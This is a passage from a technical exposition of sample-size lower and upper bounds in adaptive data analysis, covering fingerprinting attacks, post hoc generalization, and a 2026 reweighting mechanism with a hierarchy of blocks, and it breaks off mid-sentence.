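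A second theorem in their paper improves Hardt and Ullman's reconstruction result in the same way. If one-way functions exist, every efficient mechanism that answers on the order of n² adaptive queries to within 1/1000 of the sample averages is blatantly non-private, even if a fraction β of the answers are wrong. This means that its answers reveal almost all of the records. The change at around n² queries is sharp, since a mechanism that answers fewer queries accurately can still guarantee differential privacy for every record.

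### How large the constant is

Steinke and Ullman state the length of their code explicitly. Apart from rounding, it is

ℓ = 64 · (6πn / (1/2 − β)²)² · ln(32/δ)

With β = 0, the expression in brackets is 24πn, or about 75.4n, and its square is about 5,685n². With δ = 1/1000, the logarithm is ln(32,000), or about 10.37. The product is

64 · 5,685 · 10.37 · n² ≈ 3.8 million · n²

A mechanism that is accurate for k queries must therefore have more than about √k/1,900 records. (Rounding the logarithm up to 11 gives 4.0 million and √k/2,000.)

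For comparison, the table also gives the number of records that is enough for queries fixed in advance, computed from Hoeffding's inequality with the same tolerance (0.495 on the scale from 0 to 1) and a 5% chance of failure.

| Adaptive queries (k) | Explicit lower bound, √k/1,900 | Records that are enough for a fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 27 |
| 1 million | 0.5 | 36 |
| 100 million | 5 | 46 |
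| 10 billion | 53 | 55 |
| 1 trillion | 526 | 64 |

For up to a million queries, the explicit bound implies only that a mechanism needs at least one record. The bound exceeds the number needed for a fixed list of queries only when there are more than about ten billion queries. For a sample of 10,000 records, the attack in the proof would take about 377 trillion queries.

Most of this constant comes from the proof. Steinke and Ullman did not try to optimize it, and they describe the constants in their definition of accuracy as arbitrary. The constant is larger partly because the tracer accuses a user whose score passes the threshold at any time, even if the score would have fallen back later. Steinke and Ullman bound the highest score an innocent user ever reaches with a general inequality for sums of independent variables, which makes the threshold four times as high relative to the score's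 random movement and the code sixteen times as long. Laarhoven and colleagues instead argue by symmetry that a score that passes the threshold has at least an even chance of ending above it, so checking scores throughout, rather than only at the end, at most doubles the probability of a false accusation.

As a result, their code is much shorter. Its length is between about 5 and 9 times n²·ln(N/ε) for large groups and the error probabilities they consider, where ε is the probability of accusing anyone innocent. For the 25 pirates in the simulation, it has 116,561 columns, while Steinke and Ullman's formula gives 2.4 billion. The shorter code has no constant columns and requires answers that are consistent with the group, so the two codes do not serve quite the same purpose. But adding constant columns alone would make it only about four times as long, since they leave every score unchanged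 and one column in four would still be ordinary.

The normal approximation suggests that, with δ = 1/1000, a tighter analysis might show that tracing takes about 34n² ordinary columns, or 136n² including the constant ones. The lower bound would then be about √k/12, which is 86 records for a million queries and 9 for 10,000. A sample of 10,000 records would suffice for at most about 14 billion queries. By the same approximation, Hardt and Ullman's attack on such a sample takes 140 trillion.

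These estimates are not theorems, and even they are small compared with real test sets. They also assume a tolerance so loose that an answer is hardly better than a guess. A developer who wants scores accurate to within one percentage point needs many more records, but the theorem does not establish how many because it is stated for the loose tolerance.

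## How the lower bound grows as more accuracy is demanded

Steinke and Ullman's theorem holds even when the mechanism's answer may differ from the true average by nearly one half on a scale from 0 to 1. A short argument extends the theorem to any smaller error α by making the hard population a small part of a larger one.

### Diluting the hard population

Let P₀ be the population in Steinke and Ullman's attack. The analyst builds a new population P in which a record comes from P₀ with probability 2.1α and is otherwise a fixed dummy record. Every query is 0 on the dummy, so

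q(P) = 2.1α · q(P₀)

If an answer is within α of q(P), dividing it by 2.1α gives a number within 1/2.1, or about 0.476, of q(P₀). The original attack works with errors of up to 0.495, so this is accurate enough.

Only about 2.1αn of the mechanism's n records come from P₀. With 10,000 records and α = 0.01, about 210 come from P₀ and the rest are identical dummies. If a mechanism could answer k queries about P from n records, it could also answer k queries about P₀ from about 2.1αn records by adding the dummies itself. Steinke and Ullman proved that answering k queries about P₀ takes at least order √k records from P₀. Therefore n must be at least of order √k/α, provided, as before, that either the mechanism is efficient and one-way functions exist, or the records are very long.

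The mechanism also has to estimate a single average to within α. Suppose the share of the population with some attribute is either slightly less than 1/2 − α or slightly more than 1/2 + α, so that no answer is within α of both. The expected number of records with the attribute differs by about 2αn between the two cases, and the standard deviation in each case is about √n/2. To tell the cases apart, the mechanism needs αn to be at least comparable to √n, so n must be at least of order 1/α². For α = 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the normal approximation gives about 6,800 records.

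Together, the two requirements give a lower bound of order

√k/α + 1/α²

Ignoring constants, the first term is larger when k exceeds 1/α². If a developer wants scores accurate to within one percentage point, the rough estimate for a million queries rises from 86 records to about 4,100, which is still fewer than the 6,800 needed to score a single classifier.

### A gap of up to 1/α

In 2015, *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* compared the √k/α lower bound with the √k/α² records that the noise method needs and called the gap significant. For a million queries, without constants and logarithmic factors, the two rates compare as follows:

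| Accuracy (α) | Lower bound, √k/α + 1/α² | Noise method, √k/α² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,100 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 110,000 | 10 million |
| 0.001 | 2 million | 1 billion |

A better attack on the diluted population would not close this gap, because adding noise already keeps the answers accurate there. The noise method normally needs a privacy parameter ε of order α to keep the expected difference between the sample and population averages below α. But a query that is 0 on the dummy has a population average of at most 2.1α, and privacy limits its expected sample average to e^ε times that, apart from the tiny allowance η. With ε = 0.3, the expected sample average exceeds the population average by at most 0.74α. The mechanism can therefore use a constant ε, and order √k/α records are enough against this attack.

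The gap remained until November 2026, when the new mechanism matched the lower bound. Researchers had shown much earlier that methods of the usual kind could not match it.

### Accuracy on the sample and on the population

The noise method's answers are close to both the sample averages and the population averages. The accuracy game requires only that answers be close to the population averages, and a mechanism can achieve this with answers far from its sample averages.

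A mechanism that answers each query from a fresh block of records can be accurate for the population but not for the sample. Suppose the sample has 100 equal blocks and the mechanism reports each block's exact average. After 50 queries, an analyst may have reconstructed the first 50 blocks, as described earlier. The analyst then asks a query that is 1 on those records and 0 on all others. Its average over the whole sample is 1/2, but if the population is large, its population average is close to 0. The mechanism computes its answer from block 51 and reports about 0, which is off by about 1/2 from the sample average.

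Post hoc generalization rules out such queries. A mechanism has this property with parameters α and δ if, for every population and every method of choosing a query q from the mechanism's output,

Pr[ |q(S) − q(P)| > α ] ≤ δ

Rachel Cummings and colleagues introduced the property in 2016 as robust generalization. Queries whose values on the sample and the population differ greatly still exist, but nobody can find one from the algorithm's output. An algorithm has the property if it is differentially private or if a small part of the sample is enough to determine its output.

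If a mechanism has the post hoc generalization property and its answers are within α of the population averages, they are within 2α of the sample averages. Conversely, if every answer is within α of both averages, the two averages differ by at most 2α on every query the analyst asks. Apart from a factor of two, requiring post hoc generalization of an accurate mechanism is therefore the same as requiring it to be sample-accurate too.

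Nissim, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization*, proved that a mechanism with this property needs at least order

√k / (α²·√log(1/α))

records to answer k adaptive queries to within α. This matches the noise method up to logarithmic factors. At the time, all general-purpose methods that improved on fresh data relied on the property for their guarantees, including private multiplicative weights. More careful tuning of the noise could not have produced a substantially better rate.

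### A final query that exposes the sample

The proof again uses a fingerprinting attack, but with a finer scoring rule. Against a natural mechanism, it works as follows:

1. Let the population be uniform over 8n/α records.
2. In each round, draw a secret bias p uniformly between 0 and 1. Give each record the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, except that accused records always get 0.
3. Ask for the average and receive an answer a. Add (a − p)·(c − p) to the score of each record that is not yet accused, where c is the record's value.
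4. Accuse every record whose score, positive or negative, comes close to a threshold τ, and freeze its score.
5. After k rounds, ask a final query whose value on each record is that record's score divided by τ.

Unlike Steinke and Ullman's analyst, which uses only the sign of the answer, this one also uses the size of the answer's deviation from p. The population is large enough for its average to be close to p, so an accurate answer is within about 2α of p. The analyst cuts off any deviation beyond 10α. The score of a record outside the sample is therefore a random walk with steps of order α. After k rounds the score is typically of order α√k, and the analyst sets τ slightly higher.

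The sample gains points at a rate that does not shrink with α. Suppose the mechanism reports the exact sample average and no record is accused yet. Adding up the points of all n records in the sample gives

(q(S) − p) · n·(q(S) − p) = n·(q(S) − p)²

The variance of q(S) is p(1−p)/n, so the expected total is p(1−p), which averages 1/6 over all biases. Adding independent noise with mean 0 doesn't change this expectation. For general natural mechanisms, Nissim and colleagues use a fingerprinting lemma to show that the sample's total rises by at least 1/13 of a point per round on average, as long as the answers stay close to the sample averages and few records have been accused.

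After k rounds, each record in the sample has an average score of order k/n. The sample average of the final query is this score divided by a threshold of order α√k, so it is of order √k/(αn). The population average is close to 0 because the scores outside the sample cancel out. The two averages therefore differ by more than α once n is below order √k/α².

The proof therefore establishes an either-or. With probability at least 2/3, one of two things happens:

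- In the first k rounds, the mechanism gives an inaccurate answer, or the sample and population averages of some query differ by more than α.
- They differ by more than α on the final query.

A mechanism with post hoc generalization must avoid both. If the mechanism only has to be accurate on the population, it can answer 0 to the final query, because the true answer is close to 0.

To defeat that mechanism as well, the analyst would have to continue until no useful records are left. The n records can accumulate about n·α√k points in total before they are all accused. The sample gains points in proportion to k, so it is used up when k exceeds order nα√k, that is, when n is below order √k/α. Dilution gives the same bound. The final query strengthens the bound by a factor of 1/α because it requires the records' scores to average only a fraction α of the threshold.

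With a million records and an accuracy of one percentage point (α = 0.01), the attack finds a query that violates post hoc generalization after about 10,000 queries, if we ignore constants and logarithms. Exhausting the sample would take about 100 million queries. The actual constants are again unfavourable. One step of the proof also requires α to be below about 1/1,560, so the theorem does not cover α = 0.01.

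One-time pads extend the result from natural mechanisms to all mechanisms if each record has slightly more than k bits. Using pseudorandom generators instead allows much shorter records, but the result then covers only efficient mechanisms.

### Algorithms that are safe only separately

Another weakness of post hoc generalization is that when several research groups analyse the same data, their combined results may not have this property even if each group's algorithm does. Nissim and colleagues prove this by constructing on the order of log n algorithms that each have the property with a small α but together reveal the entire sample.

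The first algorithm publishes a small part of the sample, for example the first 100 of 10,000 records. Someone who knows these records can build a query that is 1 on them and 0 elsewhere, but they raise the query's sample average by only one percentage point.

The second algorithm encrypts the next few records, using the order of the first 100 as the key. Because the records are drawn independently, their order is random whichever records the sample contains, so the encrypted output alone contains no information about any sample average. The algorithm therefore generalizes as well as one that publishes nothing. But anyone who has seen the first algorithm's output knows the order and can decrypt the records.

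A third algorithm uses the order of this longer list to encrypt a few more records, and so on. In this example, each algorithm lengthens the list by about 2.5%, and just under 200 of them reveal all 10,000 records. The analyst can then ask the query that is 1 on the sample and 0 elsewhere. If pseudorandom generators exist and the analyst is efficient, two algorithms are enough, because the second can stretch a short key to encrypt all the remaining records.

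The composition formula shows that differential privacy does not fail in this way. A data holder who cannot control how others combine the results therefore needs each algorithm to satisfy differential privacy or another condition that still holds when the results are combined.

### Gaussian queries and gradient descent

The rate √k/α² also appears in a Gaussian model. Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *A Minimax Theory for Adaptive Data Analysis*, considered queries whose sample values are jointly Gaussian and mechanisms that release the sample value plus noise. They measured accuracy by the largest expected squared error of any answer. For k queries, the smallest achievable error lies between √(k−1)/(2√3) and 2(√(k−1) + 1) times the variance of a single sample average. These bounds differ by a factor of about seven when k is large. In this model, answering 10,000 queries takes between 29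 and 202 times as many records as answering one with the same squared error.

The attack makes k − 1 independent queries that are fixed in advance and uses the noisy answers to guess whether each sample value is too high or too low. It then makes one query that is correlated with all of them in the guessed directions, much like the majority vote on a leaderboard. A single adaptive step can therefore cause about as much error as k steps. Nissim and colleagues also credit Wang's 2017 doctoral thesis with independently proving a similar bound for Gaussian queries and mechanisms that receive only the sample average of each query. Such a mechanism cannot set aside part of its sample, as the fresh-block method does.

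Gradient descent, a standard way of fitting a model, chooses its queries adaptively but is not designed to mislead. At each step it estimates from the sample how the average loss changes around the current model, then moves in the direction that reduces it. Order 1/α² records are enough to get within α of the lowest possible average loss on the population. Livni (2024), in *Making Progress Based on False Discoveries*, asked how many records are needed to make all the gradients along the way accurate as well. An arbitrary analyst who asks for about 1/α² gradients needs at least order 1/α³ records. Gradient descent needs at least about 1/α^2.5 if the mechanism satisfies post hoc generalization and uses only the losses and gradients of its records at the points visited. The proof constructs a convex loss function whose gradients contain the answers to statistical queries and steer the descent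 from one query to the next. One run fits about 1/α queries, and setting k to 1/α in √k/α² gives 1/α^2.5. At α = 0.01, ignoring constants, 10,000 records are enough for a good final model but accurate gradients require at least 100,000, so gradient descent can reach a good model by following inaccurate gradients.

### When the set of possible records is known

For short records and very many queries, the best known method is private multiplicative weights, which needs order √(log|X|)·log k/α³ records. In December 2024, Lyu and Talwar proved that this is optimal, up to a factor of log(1/α), for mechanisms that are accurate on both the sample and the population. For mechanisms that only have to be accurate on the population, their lower bound has α² in place of α³.

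If the analyst asked all the queries in one batch, the mechanism could answer them from about log k/α² records and ignore the rest. Those records would have very high scores, but they would be too small a part of the sample for a final query to show a large gap. The analyst therefore hides the bits of each record behind random masks and reveals them over about log|X| rounds. Once a record's score passes a threshold, the analyst stops revealing its bits, and the mechanism has to use other records.

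The total score of the sample is at least of order log|X|/α², and the threshold is of order √(log|X|)/log k, up to a logarithmic factor. Dividing the total score by the threshold gives the number of records the mechanism needs to avoid running out, which is the α² bound. With a final query, the average score has to reach only a fraction α of the threshold, which adds the third factor of 1/α, as in the earlier proof. The attack behind the α³ bound succeeds with probability only of order α, compared with constant probability for the attack behind the α² bound.

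Lyu and Talwar left open whether the α³ bound also holds for mechanisms that need not be accurate on the sample. It does not, because the November 2026 mechanism of Gribelyuk and colleagues has a version for known domains that needs only √(log|X|)/α² records, up to logarithmic factors.

A third result of Lyu and Talwar, for unlimited domains, gives the √k/α bound again, for mechanisms that only have to be accurate on the population. The attack needs only about α²k adaptive rounds of 1/α² queries each. With α = 0.01, a million queries would take about 100 rounds of 10,000, ignoring constants. Limiting how often an analyst can react to the answers therefore weakens the bound only if the limit is strict. Livni had used batches of about this size to obtain a bound of √T/α² for T rounds, even when the mechanism may get a fraction of its answers wrong.

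The table below omits constants and factors of log(1/α). "Population" means the answers must be close to the population averages, and "both" means they must also be close to the sample averages.

| Records needed | Source | Accuracy required on | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/α² | Estimating one average | Population | None |
| √k/α | Steinke and Ullman, with dilution | Population | Mechanism is efficient, or records are long |
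| √k/α² | Nissim and colleagues | Both | Mechanism is efficient, or records are long |
| √k/α² | Wang and colleagues | Population, in expected squared error | Gaussian queries; mechanism releases the sample value plus noise |
| √T/α², for T rounds of about 1/α² queries | Livni | Population, for most answers | Records are long |
| 1/α³, for 1/α² gradients | Livni | Population, for most gradients | Arbitrary analyst |
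| 1/α^2.5, for gradient descent | Livni | Both | Mechanism uses only losses and gradients at the points visited |
| √k/α, in about α²k rounds | Lyu and Talwar | Population | Records have at least order α²k bits |
| √(log\|X\|)·log k/α³ | Lyu and Talwar | Both | Very many queries |
| √(log\|X\|)·log k/α² | Lyu and Talwar | Population | Very many queries |

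## A mechanism that meets the lower bound

For mechanisms that only have to be accurate on the population, the lower bound is of order √k/α + 1/α², while adding noise takes √k/α² records. Lyu and Talwar tried to close this gap by raising the lower bound. Their attack uses batches of about 1/α² queries. If it had worked with batches of constant size, the lower bound would have risen to √k/α² for every mechanism. *Finite-Size Limits of Adaptive Pauli Prediction* (2026), which compares a quantum version of the problem with the classical one, still listed the question as open in October 2026.

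Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, report a first step toward the lower bound by Xin Lyu, whose mechanism needs √k/α + 1/α⁴ records, up to logarithmic factors. This improves on adding noise only when k is larger than 1/α⁴, which is 100 million queries at an accuracy of one percentage point. In November 2026, Gribelyuk and colleagues, including Lyu, reduced the second term to 1/α², which matches the lower bound.

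### Weights that undo the bias

The new mechanism answers each query with a weighted average over its records. Suppose an analyst has found a classifier that is right on 56% of the sample but only 50% of the population. The plain average, which gives every record a weight of 1, is off by six points. If the records the classifier gets right have a weight of 0.89 and the others have a weight of 1.14, the weighted average is 50%.

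Anyone who knows the right answer can find such weights for one query. Gribelyuk and colleagues prove that if the interaction is differentially private, a single set of nearly equal weights, which they call the reference weights, almost always works for all k queries at once.

To see why they exist, imagine learning all the queries and answers first and then the records one at a time. Before the interaction, a record takes the value x with probability P(x). Given the answers and the records already seen, the probability is some other number p(x), which tends to be higher for records that fit the answers. Now multiply the record's contribution to every query by P(x)/p(x). The expected contribution to a query q is then

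Σ p(x) · (P(x)/p(x)) · q(x) = Σ P(x)·q(x) = q(P)

The weighted averages are now unbiased, and the factor P(x)/p(x) does not depend on the query. A concentration inequality similar to Hoeffding's, but valid for records revealed in sequence, implies that on the order of (log k)/τ² records are enough to bring all k weighted averages within a small fraction of τ of the population values. Here τ is an error tolerance somewhat smaller than α.

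Privacy keeps the weights close to equal. Apart from rare exceptions, it confines P(x)/p(x) to the range from e^(−ε) to e^ε, and the proof cuts off the factors that fall outside it. For a block of m records with reference weights u₁, …, u_m that add up to 1, the result is

R(u) = (m/2)·Σ (u_i − 1/m)² ≤ ε²

R(u) is half the average squared relative deviation from equal weights. In the example of the classifier, it is about 0.0073.

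The noise method needs ε to be about α because it reports unweighted averages, whose bias can be as large as e^ε − 1. With reference weights, ε can be a constant such as 1/4, since ε limits only how uneven the weights are. However, the mechanism cannot compute these weights, because they depend on the unknown population and on queries the analyst has not yet asked.

### Estimator, corrector and learner

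The mechanism instead starts with equal weights and improves them whenever they lead to a bad answer. In a simplified form, it has three parts:

1. The estimator predicts the answer to a query as the weighted average w₁q(x₁) + … + w_m q(x_m), using its current weights.
2. The corrector checks the prediction. If it is off by more than about τ, the corrector returns a sign s, which is +1 if the prediction is too low and −1 if it is too high.
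3. The learner keeps a score G_i for each record, initially 0. After a correction it adds s·q(x_i) to every score and computes new weights.

The new weights are those that maximize

V(w) = (τ/4)·(G₁w₁ + … + G_m w_m) − R(w)

among all weights that add up to 1 and lie between 0 and 8/m. The first term favours records with high scores, and the second penalizes uneven weights. As long as no weight reaches either limit, the solution is

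w_i = (1/m)·(1 + (τ/4)·(G_i − Ḡ))

where Ḡ is the average score.

Each correction is small. In the example, let τ be 0.04. The corrector finds that 56% is too high, so the learner subtracts 1 from the score of every record that the classifier gets right. These records lose 0.44% of their weight and the others gain 0.56%, which lowers the prediction from 56% to 55.75%. The two steps repeat, and after nine corrections in total the prediction is 53.8%, which is within the tolerance. The mechanism keeps the new weights for later queries.

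The limit of 8/m and the penalty also protect privacy. Replacing one record changes the scores and weights as well as one query value, but the weighted average moves by at most 16/m. A plain average moves by at most 1/m, so reweighting increases this bound by only a constant factor.

### How many corrections there can be

Let ε be the privacy parameter of the block over the whole interaction, and τ the error above which the corrector objects. Gribelyuk and colleagues show that the number of corrections is at most of order ε²/τ², however many queries the analyst asks. They compare the current weights w with the reference weights u through the potential

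Ψ = V(w) − V(u)

The potential Ψ is never negative, because the learner chooses w to maximize V. At the start, all scores are 0 and the weights are equal, so V(w) = 0, V(u) = −R(u), and Ψ = R(u), which is at most ε².

Consider what a correction does to it. The reference weights give nearly the right answer and the current weights do not, so their predictions differ by at least τ/2 in the direction of s. Adding s·q(x_i) to the scores therefore raises V(u) by at least (τ/4)·(τ/2) = τ²/8 more than it raises V(w) with the old weights. Recomputing the weights wins back at most τ²/32 of this. Each correction thus lowers Ψ by at least 3τ²/32, and since Ψ starts at no more than ε² and cannot fall below 0, there can be at most

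(32/3)·ε²/τ²

corrections. In the example, Ψ starts at 0.0073 and falls by at least 0.00015 each time, so the argument allows up to 48 corrections, compared with the nine that were needed.

The proof uses the reference weights only as a fixed point of comparison, so it doesn't matter that nobody knows them.

### The cost of a single corrector

So far we have assumed that the corrector knows when a prediction is wrong, but a real one has to work this out from data. The obvious standard is the plain average over a second block of records, held out from the first. The mechanism compares the two blocks with the sparse vector technique, also called AboveThreshold, which adds noise to both the difference and the threshold and reveals only whether the difference is too large. A long run of successful checks then causes no more privacy loss than a single one, so only corrections add to the total.

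There can still be many of them. With a constant ε for the first block and τ of order α, the limit is about 1/α² corrections. The held-out block reports plain averages, so its own privacy parameter has to be of order α, exactly as in the noise method. Putting 1/α² in place of k in √k/α² gives a block of

√(1/α²)/α² = 1/α³ records

At an accuracy of one percentage point, this is a million records, whereas the lower bound has a term of only 1/α² = 10,000.

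### A hierarchy of blocks

Gribelyuk and colleagues remove the extra factor by having the second block, the corrector, adjust its weights too. A third block checks the second, and so on up to the last block, the anchor, which always uses plain averages. There are p blocks, where p is of order log(1/α), and τ is α/(4p).

For each query, the mechanism compares the predictions of neighbouring blocks from the bottom up. If two predictions differ by more than about τ, either could be wrong, so the mechanism moves both towards each other, changing the upper block's scores only a quarter as much as the lower block's. It never changes the anchor. After each correction it starts again from the first block, because the new weights may have made blocks that agreed earlier disagree. Once all neighbours agree, it releases the first block's prediction with added noise.

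This makes progress, as measured by a joint potential that gives each block four times the weight of the one below. The reference predictions of two neighbouring blocks are both close to the population value and therefore to each other. If the current predictions disagree, at least one must be far from its reference, and the gain from moving that one outweighs any harm from moving the other.

From each block to the next, the privacy parameter halves and the limit on corrections falls by a factor of four. For α = 0.01, the formulas in the proof give 15 blocks and τ = 1/6,000:

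| Block | Privacy parameter (ε) | Most corrections from comparison with the next block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 576 million |
| 2 | 0.13 | 144 million |
| 3 | 0.065 | 36 million |
| … | … | … |
| 14 | 0.00003 | 8 |
| 15 (anchor) | 0.0000003 | – |

By the composition formula, a block that takes part in B corrections with noise of order τ needs about √B/(τε) records. Moving up one level halves both √B and ε, so the required size stays at about 1/τ². The anchor must be accurate without any reweighting, which requires a very small ε, but this doesn't make the anchor too large because it takes part in only a handful of corrections. All the blocks together therefore need about 1/α² records, up to logarithmic factors.

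The errors add up along the chain. The anchor is within τ/32 of the population average and neighbours differ by little more than τ, so the first block is off by at most about pτ = α/4. The rest of α is left for the noise.

The limit on corrections relies on privacy, and the privacy of each block relies on such a limit. To avoid circularity, the proof first analyses a version of the mechanism that stops after a preset number of corrections. This version is always private, so its reference weights exist. The potential argument then shows that it almost never reaches the preset number, so it almost always behaves exactly like the real mechanism.

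### The cost of releasing k answers

Only the first block releases answers, and the noise on them accounts for the other term in the sample size, √k/α. If the block has n records, its total privacy parameter is about √k/(nα), as in the noise method. That method requires the parameter to stay below α, but here it only has to stay below 1/√p, which is nearly constant, so n = √k/α is enough.

The full theorem says that for any number of queries k, accuracy α and failure probability δ, a sample of order

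(√k/α + 1/α²) · log⁵(k/(αδ))

is enough. Four of the five logarithms come from the size of each block and the fifth from the number of blocks. The population must have a finite set of possible records, but the mechanism does not need to know this set, and its size does not appear in the bound.

The proof of the main results has been checked by computer in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Gribelyuk and colleagues write that ChatGPT materially affected the ideas and algorithms for adaptive data analysis, but that they formulated and wrote the statements and proofs themselves. A system built on Gemini 4 also proved all the results independently. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's design, in which many agents propose partial proofs in parallel, try to refute them, and merge the surviving ideas with the criticism.

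### Orders of magnitude and actual constants

Without constants and logarithms, the three general methods that reuse the sample compare as follows at an accuracy of one percentage point:

| Method | Formula | 10,000 queries | 1 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact averages, suitably rounded | k/α² | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ |
| Averages with noise | √k/α² | 10⁶ | 10⁷ |
| New mechanism | √k/α + 1/α² | 2 × 10⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁵ |

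These numbers describe how the requirements grow and are not usable sample sizes. The 20,000 records in the last row are fewer than the 64,500 that Hoeffding's inequality requires for 10,000 queries fixed in advance, even though fixed queries are easier to answer.

The omitted factors can outweigh the gain. For 10,000 queries, the new mechanism's formula gives a number 50 times smaller than the formula for noise. But with δ = 0.05, the natural logarithm of k/(αδ) is about 17, and its fifth power is 1.3 million. The block sizes required by the proof add up to about 10¹⁸ records in this case, three quarters of them in the anchor. The same guarantee takes 645 million records with fresh blocks and about three billion with noise.

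At this accuracy, the guarantee for noise still requires fewer records as the number of queries grows. When k is very large, the new mechanism's proof requires at least 250 billion times √k records for the first block alone, while the guarantee for noise requires roughly 34 million times √k in total. The new mechanism saves a factor of 1/α, which is only 100 here, so its explicit guarantee is better than the one for noise only at accuracies far finer than any test set is used for.

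Much of this is probably slack, because the proof uses round constants such as 128 and 2²² to make its inequalities easy to verify and requires every noise value in billions of possible comparisons to be tiny. A version tuned by experiment might do well with far fewer records, but it would lack this guarantee. Gribelyuk and colleagues report no experiments, and they published the Lean proof alongside the paper but no implementation for analysing data.

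They also give no running time for the mechanism, but we can estimate one from the algorithm. For each query, the mechanism evaluates the query on all N records and compares p − 1 pairs of predictions. Each correction then requires new weights for at most two blocks and another scan. The total is about N·(k + 1/α²) steps, up to logarithmic factors, plus the cost of evaluating the queries. The mechanism stores only one score and one weight per record and doesn't store earlier queries. It is therefore efficient in the sense of Steinke and Ullman's theorem, so no lower bound for efficient mechanisms can exceed √k/α + 1/α² by more than logarithmic factors.

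The proof for the new mechanism covers one sequence of queries, so if a leaderboard runs on several servers, they would have to share one set of stored weights. Cohen and Stemmer point out a similar restriction in their application of Lyu's earlier mechanism, which requires a single instance to answer all the queries in sequence. A mechanism that only adds noise to averages can run as several independent copies on the same sample, with a guarantee that depends on the total number of queries.

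### Why the bounds for sample-accurate mechanisms still hold

The lower bounds by Nissim and colleagues and by Lyu and Talwar apply to mechanisms whose answers must be close to the sample averages. The new mechanism can use fewer records than those bounds require because its answers only have to be close to the population averages.

An analyst can still use the mechanism's answers to find a query whose sample average is wrong. For example, the final query in the attack by Nissim and colleagues has high values on the records that the attack has nearly identified. Its population average is close to 0, but its plain average over the first block can be well above α, since that block's ε is nearly constant. The answers have revealed much less about the records in the blocks near the top, so the query's average there stays close to 0. The comparisons detect this disagreement, and the learner lowers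 the weights of the records with the highest values, which are the ones the analyst has come closest to identifying.

This correction moves the answer away from the sample average, so it would count as an error for a mechanism that must also be sample-accurate. The stronger lower bounds rely on the requirement of sample accuracy, which the new mechanism does not satisfy.

### When the set of possible records is known

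When the set X of possible records is known, Gribelyuk and colleagues improve on private multiplicative weights. They keep its estimate of the population but replace the noisy sample averages used to check that estimate, which reduces the 1/α³ factor in the sample size to 1/α².

For each query, the new version computes the average under its guess and uses the hierarchy to test whether the population average lies within about α/2 of it. The hierarchy returns "accept", "high" or "low". If it returns "accept", the mechanism reports the average under the guess. Otherwise, the mechanism gets a number from the hierarchy, reports that number, and corrects the guess by multiplicative weights.

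As in the original method, only the corrections use up a significant amount of privacy, and there are at most about 4·ln|X|/α² of them. Substituting their number for k in √k/α gives √(ln|X|)/α², and the theorem states a sample size of order

( 1/α² + min( √k/α, √(ln|X|)/α² ) ) · log⁵(k/(αδ))

For records with 100 yes-or-no attributes and α = 0.01, √(ln|X|)/α² is about 83,000, while √(ln|X|)/α³ is about 8.3 million. The mechanism still stores a weight for each of the 2^100 possible records, so it reduces the number of samples needed but not the computation.

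Lyu and Talwar's lower bound for population accuracy alone is √(log|X|)·log k/α², up to a factor of log(1/α), and its construction needs at least about log|X|/α² queries. At about that number of queries, √k/α reaches √(log|X|)/α², and the minimum in the new theorem switches from its first term to its second. Beyond it, the two bounds agree in their dependence on α and on the number of possible records, apart from logarithmic factors in 1/α. However, the lower bound grows with log k, while the upper bound grows with (log k)⁵. This difference is substantial for very long sequences of queries, and neither paper determines which power is right.

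## Which conditions the lower bound depends on

The lower bound of order √k/α + 1/α² describes the worst case. In Steinke and Ullman's attack, the records are long and contain secret keys. The analyst knows the whole population, reacts to every answer and wants the mechanism to fail. Few real analyses have all these features, and when some are missing, a mechanism can answer far more queries from the same sample. The attack also uses independent records, and correlated records make the mechanism's task harder.

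### Few possible records

If n is much larger than the number of possible records, |X|, the sample determines the answer to every query. For a given sample, the largest error |q(S) − q(P)| always occurs at a query that takes only the values 0 and 1, and there are 2^|X| such queries. Applying Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to all of them at once gives

n ≥ (|X|·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2α²)

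With this many records, plain averages are accurate for every query, no matter how many queries the analyst asks or whether the analyst knows the entire sample. For records with six yes-or-no attributes, |X| is 64, and about 9,600 records are enough for an accuracy of five percentage points with a 5% chance of failure. Ten attributes and an accuracy of one percentage point require about 3.6 million records.

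Each further attribute roughly doubles this number, so it soon becomes impractical. Private multiplicative weights can then take over, since its sample only has to grow with √(log|X|). At constant accuracy it answers about 2^(n/√(log|X|)) queries, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. The √k in the lower bound therefore applies only up to about log|X| queries, and Gribelyuk and colleagues state the bound for a known domain as

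min(√k, √(log|X|))/α + 1/α²

The obstacle to using private multiplicative weights is again its running time, which is proportional to |X|. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give about a million possible records, which any computer can handle. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.2 million bits, so |X| is a number with more than 360,000 digits.

A test set of 10,000 such images is an intermediate case. Steinke and Ullman's theorem for mechanisms with unlimited computing power requires records at least on the order of n² bits long, or 100 million bits here, and the records for these images are too short. A mechanism that beats the √k rate may therefore exist, but nobody could run private multiplicative weights on these images. The theorem for efficient mechanisms applies because its minimum record length is much lower and these images meet it.

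The lower bound does not apply when the number of possible records is small enough, as it can be for a survey with a handful of multiple-choice questions. Test sets of images, text or program code always have too many possible records for this exception.

### A population close to a known distribution

The lower bound for efficient mechanisms also requires that the mechanism have almost no prior information about the population. Huh (2026), in *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions*, considers the opposite case, in which the population P is λ-dense relative to a known distribution G. This means that no record is more than 1/λ times as likely under P as under G. The mechanism must be able to sample efficiently from G, but it does not need a description of how P differs from G.

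Huh proves that an efficient mechanism can then answer k adaptive queries to within α, with probability at least 1 − δ, from a sample of order

log(k/α)/(λα⁴) + log(1/δ)/α²

The queries take the values −1 and 1. The bound depends on the number of queries only through its logarithm, as it does for a list of queries fixed in advance, and it does not depend on the length of the records.

Suppose an engineer generates random designs with a program that anyone can run, and tests some of them for failure. The rule that decides which designs fail is unknown. Let G be the distribution that draws a design from the same program and labels it by a coin flip. Given a design, its true label has probability 1 in the population and 1/2 under G, so every labelled design is at most twice as likely in the population as under G, and λ is 1/2.

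The mechanism keeps a list of earlier queries on which its prediction was wrong. For each new query, it does the following:

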